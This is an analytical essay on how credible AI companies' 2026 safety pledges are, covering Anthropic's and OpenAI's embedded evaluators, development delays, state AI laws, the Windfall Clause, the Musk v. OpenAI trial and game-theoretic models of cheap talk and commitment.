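Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a longer text, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. He gave no target speed and said that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Two of the three steps he proposed, common standards among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, need other people's agreement.

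Anthropic committed on its own to the remaining step, which is to embed outside evaluators. They have roughly an employee's access, and they check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. This pledge fits the separating condition better than anything in OpenAI's statement, because a developer with more to hide loses more by letting evaluators in. Outsiders can also see whether the evaluators have arrived. Once there, the evaluators are more likely to notice if the company breaks its other promises, which makes those promises riskier to fake.

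Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, while Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" and promised nothing. Outsiders learn little from a pledge alone if a competitor can match it within hours, so the terms that each company then gave its evaluators are better evidence.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings but could demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio,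 a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, although a group of evaluators had written that nobody with such ties should do the job. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a developer can send a signal without taking the action it represents. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluators has an obvious way to fake a signal. So by December Anthropic had kept its pledge fairly well with METR but only partly with the other evaluators.

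OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the access Altman had promised. Apollo, for instance, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say so when OpenAI refuses.

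Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while the company said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators' access is less useful than it appears from the contracts.

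METR also published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, estimating that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators. It therefore doesn't count towards the September pledge.

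The report does not prove Anthropic's good faith. The finding it let METR publish is awkward given its chief executive's call to slow down, but the company was about to sell shares, and faster progress is good news for most investors. It would have been harder for Anthropic to let METR publish a finding that the company had ignored its own safety rules.

### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei called for laws on testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also listed steps Anthropic was already taking, which were more expensive than inspectors. The company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety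 projects. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the objection to OpenAI's pause doesn't apply. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

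Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because only Anthropic knows whether it could have started training in November. The computing power or data might have been late anyway. The company kept releasing models that autumn, including updates to its best ones, so customers would hardly have noticed the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which doesn't explain why. If investors were rewarding the delay, it cost the shareholders nothing. Comparing the rise with other AI companies' share prices that day would help show whether they were.

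The essay also contains a promise much like OpenAI's about superintelligence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because the condition depends on what the company believes, nobody outside could tell if Anthropic broke the promise.

### What 1,200 signatures reveal

Employees of the same companies raised the subject first. *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement of 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the signatories want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They don't ask for a pause or promise to do anything if the government ignores them.

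Most of the employees who signed the open letter risked little by doing so. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen also signed, so few junior colleagues at their companies were defying their bosses. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI supported the idea as a company, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

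A copy of the signatory list made on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, almost a quarter, are anonymous. A reckless person has no reason to fake an anonymous signature, because no employer, customer or voter can credit an unknown person with being responsible (B is zero in the formula). If the organisers checked that these people work where they say they do, their signatures may be among the more sincere, even though they risked nothing by signing. The anonymous signatures also suggest that some employees did expect trouble if they signed by name.

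The signatories don't agree on much beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments from some of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines sees the main value in a shared awareness that developers need to coordinate, and would prefer that developers design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

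Schulman's point may be the best case for the letter. A researcher at Google who privately wanted a slower pace might have assumed that nobody at OpenAI did. After the letter, researchers at both companies who wanted a slower pace knew about each other, and knew that the others knew. That helps them coordinate, even if no signature proves anything about the signer. A few resignations are better evidence of what people believe than several hundred signatures, because an employee who resigns over the same worry gives up a salary. Some researchers did leave Anthropic and speak publicly before Amodei wrote his first essay.

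### Recruitment, lobbying and share sales

Sceptics explain all three texts more simply, saying that warning about AI is good for business. Amodei partly agrees. In Part 2 he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win large business customers.

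Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for its share sale by the time the September essay appeared, and the sale on 19 November raised $81 billion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei promised money to support his policy proposals and show that the company was serious. A company can't recover what it spends on lobbying, but the spending also buys influence over the rules, so a company that cared only about its market position might do the same.

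However, the argument that developers benefit from publishing these texts doesn't refute what the texts say. The separating condition assumes that the developer wants a reward, since without one no developer would bother to signal. Amodei's "race to the top" also depends on a reward, because he expects other companies to copy safe practices once recruits and customers favour them. Sceptics argue that a company can collect the reward without changing what it does. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei is protecting Anthropic's position, citing his intellectual honesty and careful argument. This is weak evidence, since a good writer can sound sincere whatever their purpose.

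Outsiders can learn more from a company's private conduct than from its published strategy. Before its agreement with METR, Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, as had OpenAI, and Reuters' source said Anthropic became more open only during the talks. A company that wanted credit for having evaluators more than it wanted their findings would be expected to act this way, but so might a cautious company protecting trade secrets. The record of the negotiations would show whether Anthropic fought hardest over technical details or over embarrassing conclusions.

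The rules these companies ask for are also evidence of their motives. Proposals meant to hold back competitors should mainly restrict smaller developers and those that give their models away, while proposals motivated by caution should restrict the leading developer first. OpenAI's monitorability criterion could restrict the leader first, but it is consistent with either motive until someone sets a specific threshold.

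Anthropic announced an expensive delay 11 days after its share sale. It would have had little reason to do that if its warnings had served only to sell shares, so the timing is some evidence that they had another purpose. A listed company still cares about its share price, though. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. An extension would be hard to explain as marketing if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model and Anthropic was losing customers to it.

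## What makes a written promise hold later

Anthropic's promise to extend its delay was easy to make in November but could be very hard to keep in January. This is time inconsistency, as when a leader wants to revise a mission after the staff have acted. Strategic texts are especially prone to it because their most important promises concern a moment that may be years away, when the author will know much more about its own position.

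### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers are equally likely to build AGI first. Winning is worth 100, but 20% of the time the race ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Each developer therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40.

The two developers could agree now that whoever falls behind will stand aside, much as OpenAI promises in its assist clause. The leader can then take more care, which cuts the risk of disaster to 5%. In return, the leader gives the other developer 10 of the 100. Since neither knows which role it will have, each expects 0.95 × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10) = 47.5, and both should sign.

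A year later, one party has fallen behind but still has a 30% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 from racing and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from keeping its promise, so it races.

| | Racing | Keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer, before anyone leads | 40 | 47.5 |
| The leader, a year later | 56 | 85.5 |
| The laggard, a year later | 24 | 9.5 |

The agreement is still worth more to the two of them together, 95 against 80, so the leader could offer the laggard a larger share. Both gain if that share is between about 25 and 41. But the laggard would have to stop first and collect its share later, from a company that by then had AGI and no longer needed its cooperation. The leader's promise to give up that share is therefore as doubtful as the laggard's promise to stop.

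If the share stays at 10, the penalty for breaking the agreement must be at least 14.5 for the laggard to keep it. If outsiders have a 50% chance of proving the breach, the penalty must be at least 29.

In the example, the only harm from a disaster is losing the prize. If the laggard also counts disaster itself as a harm of size *D*, then racing, which raises the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, adds an expected harm of 0.15 × *D*. The laggard keeps its promise once this exceeds 14.5, which happens when *D* exceeds about 97. A developer that considers disaster about as bad as winning is good would therefore keep its promise without outside enforcement.

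### Promising before anyone leads

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration should begin early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, he thought this would be difficult because few people consider the project important at that stage. He suggested that the right first step might be to promote a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by ethical ideals that most people share. OpenAI's mission, written four years later, resembles the first half of this principle.

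The principle is easy to accept early, when no one has to give anything up, so early acceptance is little evidence that a party will honor it later. One member of the reading group commented that everybody would support it beforehand, but that a party with an advantage was unlikely to share. The principle also doesn't specify how much a winner must share or who would enforce it, so a winner could keep nearly everything and still claim to be serving humanity.

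Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the summary, thought Bostrom's model of a race was probably too simple. For example, developers may take care even while they compete if customers reward safe products. If this lowered the risk of disaster from racing to 10% in the example above, each developer's expected value would rise to 45, and the early agreement would add only 2.5. By contrast, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a simple model in which each racer rationally spends less on safety to improve its chances of winning, even though this makes a disaster in which nobody wins more likely.

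O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a more exact promise, in which AI companies would commit to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The rates work like income-tax brackets, with profits measured as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

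"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company would owe about $488 billion a year, just under a tenth of its profits. But if it saw only a 1% chance of such profits in 2019, its expected cost then would be about $649 million in 2010 dollars. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, and a plain calculation at 10% a year gives nearer $1.1 billion, but either sum is small for a promise that could later cost hundreds of billions.

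Sharing agreements can be worth making even if they do nothing for safety. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to house insurance, which benefits both sides only if they sign before lightning strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China fixing their shares of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise get more.

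Such a deal appeals to a country if each extra unit of resources matters less to it than the last. Suppose a government values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it. A 50% chance of 100 units is then worth 5, the same as a certain 25 units, so the government would much prefer a guaranteed 50. According to the reading-group summary, Bostrom cautions that returns may diminish less in future if wealth can buy people more time. Unlike a homeowner, who can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, a country that had fallen far behind would have no court able to make the winner share.

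### Company structure and contracts

In 2019, OpenAI tried to build its promises into its legal structure when it created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called the arrangement "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received nothing.

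A cap on returns reduces the laggard's temptation to race. If its owners can take no more than 35 from a victory, racing is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 35 = 8.4 to them, less than the 9.5 they get by standing aside. But the cap works better on investors than on an idealistic board, because the nonprofit receives the rest of the prize and its directors may want to win money they expect to spend well.

The larger weakness was that OpenAI could change the structure. It described itself as "legally and personally" committed to the mission, but said in the same passage that it might update the arrangement as the world changed. In October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, it replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Officials can influence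 how a charity changes its promise, but they can also agree to let the change go ahead.

A contract with an outside party is harder to rewrite. The Windfall Clause could take this form, although this raises the question of whether directors may promise away so much of their shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they may, because American courts judge such a decision by what directors could expect when they made it, not by how it turned out. Stock options offer a precedent. In 2005, the year investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable at the time, even though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay at a company of that size.

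O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. A signatory might, for example, book its profits in an affiliate that never signed. Careful drafting and monitoring would help, but they concede that the clause alone probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks the law. The other party to the contract must also want to enforce it. A charity that depended on the company for funds might accept less than it was owed, much as the board in Bolton and colleagues' model would waive a fine.

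The clause also does more to share the prize than to discourage racing. In the $5 trillion example, the donation lowers the laggard's value from racing only from 24 to about 21.7. Even if the winner had to give away half the prize, racing would still be worth 12 to the laggard, compared with 9.5 for standing aside.

A contract to stop the race would also run into competition law, which exists to prevent deals like one competitor paying another to leave the market. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies may need government permission to make binding promises to each other, even for safety.

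### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have tested whether a court would enforce a founding promise. Musk, a co-founder who had donated $38 million, claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit venture into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

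After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. That was the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). Musk had three years to bring the claims and filed them on 5 August 2024, but the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims.

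OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive because, in his view, it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo called it technical and pointed out that the jury had made no finding about the trust. Savitt may be right about Musk's motives, but the verdict was technical, as Molo said. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or whether those promises were legally binding.

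Musk's case against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce a broad promise when a company departs from it in steps. Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, OpenAI set up the for-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment, or at least that he didn't know of it before then. The judge twice declined to end the case before trial, because the two sides disputed facts that a jury had to settle. A donor who sues at the first step may be unable to show much harm, but waiting for clear proof risks missing the deadline to sue. A charter could reduce this problem by defining a breach, or by requiring the company to certify its compliance every year, which would give readers a recent statement to challenge.

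An appeal may not settle the question either. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the case, reports that Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. As of August, the court hadn't granted it and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition between AI companies. The judge has appointed a mediator, so the whole dispute could end in a settlement.

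### Auditors, employees and public pressure

An outside auditor raises the chance that somebody notices a breach. If the laggard gains 14.5 by breaking the agreement and loses 20 when caught, the chance of being caught has to exceed 14.5/20, or about 73%, to deter it. An auditor who raises that chance from 50% to 80% would therefore deter a breach, but only if somebody with the power to impose the penalty learns what the auditor found. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, which may prefer to keep a bad report private.

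The choice of auditor matters too. In October 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This should make it harder for a company to present a friendly consultant as an independent auditor, though validated auditors will still want to keep paying clients.

Employees can often detect a breach of a written promise before any auditor does, but they don't always side with the people trying to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, the board couldn't run the company without them, and Altman returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats. Employees who held a stake in the company had a financial reason to want him back, whatever their contracts said about the Charter.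 They may also have believed the company would serve its mission better under him.

Public pressure is similarly limited, because customers who are angry that a developer dropped a safety promise may still want the better model it released by doing so. Competition has already led companies to abandon some of their pledges.

### California's SB 53 and the laws after it

A legislature can set a penalty that neither the company nor its customers can waive. California did so in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

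Such a company must publish and comply with a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and security against model theft. The law lets the company decide where to set the thresholds. The company may also change the framework, but after any material change it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

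Suppose a developer's framework requires two months of outside testing before it releases a dangerous model, and a rival then releases a similar model early. If the developer skips the testing without changing its framework, it violates SB 53. If it first shortens the required period to two weeks and publishes a justification in time, the law seems to allow the release. Developers can therefore still withdraw a promise openly, although the law makes it harder to break one quietly. The law also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less in the first place.

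The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If winning the race were worth $100 billion, the laggard would gain $14.5 billion by breaking its word, or 14,500 times that penalty. Bad publicity and damaged relations with officials might hurt a company much more than the penalty if a breach were proven, but the penalty alone wouldn't deter a company that expected to win.

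SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that falsely claims to have tested its safeguards could violate this rule whether the claim appears in a formal framework, a charter or a chief executive's essay. A sincere promise that the company later abandons is much less likely to violate it, since the promise wasn't false when the company made it. Promises to share profits or assist a rival mostly fall outside the law, which defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

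The law makes violations easier to find by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on its response. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

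New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator and raises the maximum penalty for repeated violations to $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory safety audits, while California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not specify how much those assessors must do.

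Federal law could override these duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's federal contract. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that Crowell & Moring describe as similar in many respects to the state laws and the White House accord, with provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. The Act could strengthen or weaken the existing duties, depending on its penalties and how much state law it displaced.

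### What has followed the White House accord

The accord calls for many of the same measures as these laws but sets no penalty for breaking it. Its signatories wrote that they were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that keeps its word to its own disadvantage has no assurance that the other five will do the same.

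The deadlines agreed on 3 December make a breach easier to identify. CNA reports that, besides forming their teams and hiring auditors, the companies are to announce by 31 December how they will implement controls to stop their models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The board committees due to meet by 31 January will review each company's compliance, so the companies will largely judge themselves. None of these deadlines had passed by early December.

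Existing law may give the accord some force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk legal action. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord's implementation. That role lets him closely follow what the companies promise, but it also makes him part of an administration that wants them to keep moving fast.

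A signatory could bind itself further by copying the accord's commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53. If the company promised in that framework to have an outside auditor check its safeguards before each release, California could penalize it for skipping the audit. Without that promise, a company that dismissed its auditor to catch up with competitors would break the accord but not necessarily California law.

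## Why a text says less as interests diverge

Most sentences in a charter or an accord promise nothing that an auditor could check or a court could enforce. They are cheap talk, but readers can still learn from them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would find the demanding job too stressful, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and nobody can tell how well she does it, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer learns nothing from her answer.

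AI developers and their readers are usually between these two cases. A developer and a regulator both want to avoid a disaster, but the developer will accept a little more risk to release its model sooner.

### How much an author can credibly say

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a reader can learn when interests partly differ. Suppose a developer knows how safe its unreleased model is, on a scale from 0 (it should stay in the laboratory) to 1 (anyone may use it for anything). Call this figure *s*. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. It reads the developer's statement and then chooses a level of public access, *y*, on the same scale. Their losses are

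regulator: (y − s)²

developer: (y − s − b)²

The regulator wants access to match safety, and the developer always wants *b* more than that. Both know *b*, which measures how far their interests diverge. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the access granted and the access it wants. A large error is therefore much worse than a small one, and the developer, like the regulator, can end up with more access than it wants.

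The developer can't credibly report an exact figure under these conditions. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the model's true safety is 0.5. If the regulator believed whatever figure it read, the developer would write 0.6. A regulator who expects this subtracts 0.1, so the developer writes 0.7, and this escalation makes the figures uninformative. Broad claims can still be informative. If the regulator recognises only a few of them, every available exaggeration may be bigger than the developer wants. Farrell and Rabin argue that people who conclude that talk is worthless whenever interests differ are wrongly assuming that a meaningful statement has to be exact.

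When b = 0.1, the developer can credibly make two distinct claims. It writes "needs restrictions" if *s* is below 0.3 and "broadly safe" if *s* is above 0.3. The regulator responds by setting access at the middle of the claimed range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like access of 0.3. It would get 0.15 by telling the truth and 0.65 by exaggerating, and it tells the truth because 0.65 is much further from 0.3. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between them.

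The same reasoning gives the general rule. At each boundary, the developer's preferred access must lie halfway between the middles of the ranges on either side. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, this requires (M − L)/4 = b, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, they fill the whole scale when

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

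The lowest range must have a positive length, so *N* different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.01, seven messages give 0.84 and eight give 1.12, so the developer can use at most seven. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the regulator's average loss.

| Divergence (*b*) | Most messages | Boundaries between them | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
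| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

When *b* is 0.25 or more, the developer writes the same thing whatever it knows, and the regulator does just as well without reading it. A competitor's release can raise *b* by making each month of delay hurt the developer more, even if the developer is as honest as before. The regulator can then distinguish only two levels of safety, or none, from wording that used to distinguish several.

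The ranges also get wider in the direction the developer wants to exaggerate. With b = 0.05, the most worrying message covers 13% of the scale and the most reassuring one covers 53%, so an admission that a model is dangerous is much more precise than an assurance that it is safe.

The developer loses from this too. Its average loss equals the regulator's plus b², which for b = 0.1 comes to about 0.041. If it could commit in advance to publishing the exact figure, its loss would be only b², or 0.01. So a developer might welcome outside evaluators even if nobody gave it credit for admitting them. But it may regret the arrangement once it knows the figure, which is again the problem of time inconsistency. For example, a developer whose model is at 0.6 gets access of 0.65 by calling it "broadly safe", but only 0.6 if the evaluators publish the figure.

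Real readers rarely know *b*, and a text usually covers several subjects at once, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The parties also may not use all the messages available to them. If readers ignore every statement, authors have no reason to choose their words with care, which makes readers right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this outcome "babbling" and show that it is always logically possible. They find it absurd between people who share a language, because people normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. It may be less absurd when the reader is an official who has seen dozens of interchangeable statements about responsible AI.

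### Promises in a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma

Authors also state their intentions, which they can still change. Whether a reader should believe them depends on what the authors gain from keeping their word. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two games. In the stag hunt, two hunters need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch rabbits alone. In their prisoner's dilemma, two business partners choose between high and low effort.

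| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (stag, high effort) | 9 each | 7 each |
| Only one cooperates | 0 for that player, 8 for the other | 5 for that player, 8 for the other |
| Neither cooperates (rabbits, low effort) | 7 each | 6 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, low effort gives each partner a higher payoff whatever the other does. It yields 8 rather than 7 if the other works hard, and 6 rather than 5 if not. Both therefore end up with 6, when they could have had 7 by working hard. In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to join in, since 9 is more than 8. But a hunter left alone with the stag does badly, so hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other turns up is above 7/8.

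Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once believed, and self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend who wants to eat with you, passes both. "I will work hard", said in the prisoner's dilemma, fails both, because the speaker will slack even if believed and always wants the other player to work.

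The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed does best to keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the promise conveys nothing, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits would make it too. That hunter gets 8 if the other goes after the stag and only 7 if the other catches rabbits. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would help the hunters anyway.

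They apply the idea to two competing firms, one of which says it will cut output if the other does. The proposal is self-committing because the firms could sustain it by returning to full competition as soon as either cheats. It isn't self-signalling, since each firm gains if its competitor cuts output first. Competition authorities still object to such conversations, which suggests they expect the conversations to work. Plaintiffs who sue AI companies for talking about pacing evidently expect something similar.

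*The Stag Hunt*, a book about the game, notes that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Suppose each of the White House accord's six companies gains from restraint only if all the others join in, with the payoffs above. If a company is 95% sure that each of the other five will show restraint, and treats their choices as independent, it is only 77% sure that all five will. That is below the 7/8 it needs to choose restraint, so it doesn't, although it trusts each of the other companies individually.

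### What people do with promises nobody can enforce

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's objection on 252 people, nearly all of them undergraduates in Barcelona. They played ten rounds for money with changing, anonymous partners and earned about $10 on average. In the stag hunts, two players who cooperated earned 90 points each, and two who played safe earned 70 each. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked their intended move on a slip of paper, and the experimenters passed the slip to the other player.

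| Game | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt without messages | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 2% |

When senders in the stag hunt promised to cooperate before choosing, they and their partners each cooperated about 94% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of messages promised cooperation, but only about one sender in ten kept the promise, and few partners believed the promises. Charness didn't run a prisoner's dilemma without messages, so the messages may have helped slightly, but they didn't make cooperation common.

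The result for messages sent after the choice is the most interesting for readers of strategic texts. The payoffs and the words on the slip were almost the same, but recipients knew the sender had already decided, and many of them seem to have asked what the sender stood to gain from being believed. The groups varied so much that the strictest statistical test couldn't distinguish this version from play without messages. Readers of a company's pledge might similarly ask whether its leaders wrote it before or after they fixed the release date.

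Talk worked less well in other stag hunt experiments. In one by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, both players sent messages at the same time. They announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had announced cooperation, they followed through only half the time. Charness then used the same payoffs with one-way written messages, and 84% of pairs cooperated. He couldn't say whether the difference came from the form of the messages or from the participants. Aumann's objection therefore fails as a general prediction, although it seems to describe some groups quite well.

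The wider evidence contradicts the theoretical prediction that talk should have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of experiments and found that people cooperated significantly more when they could communicate. A model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't.

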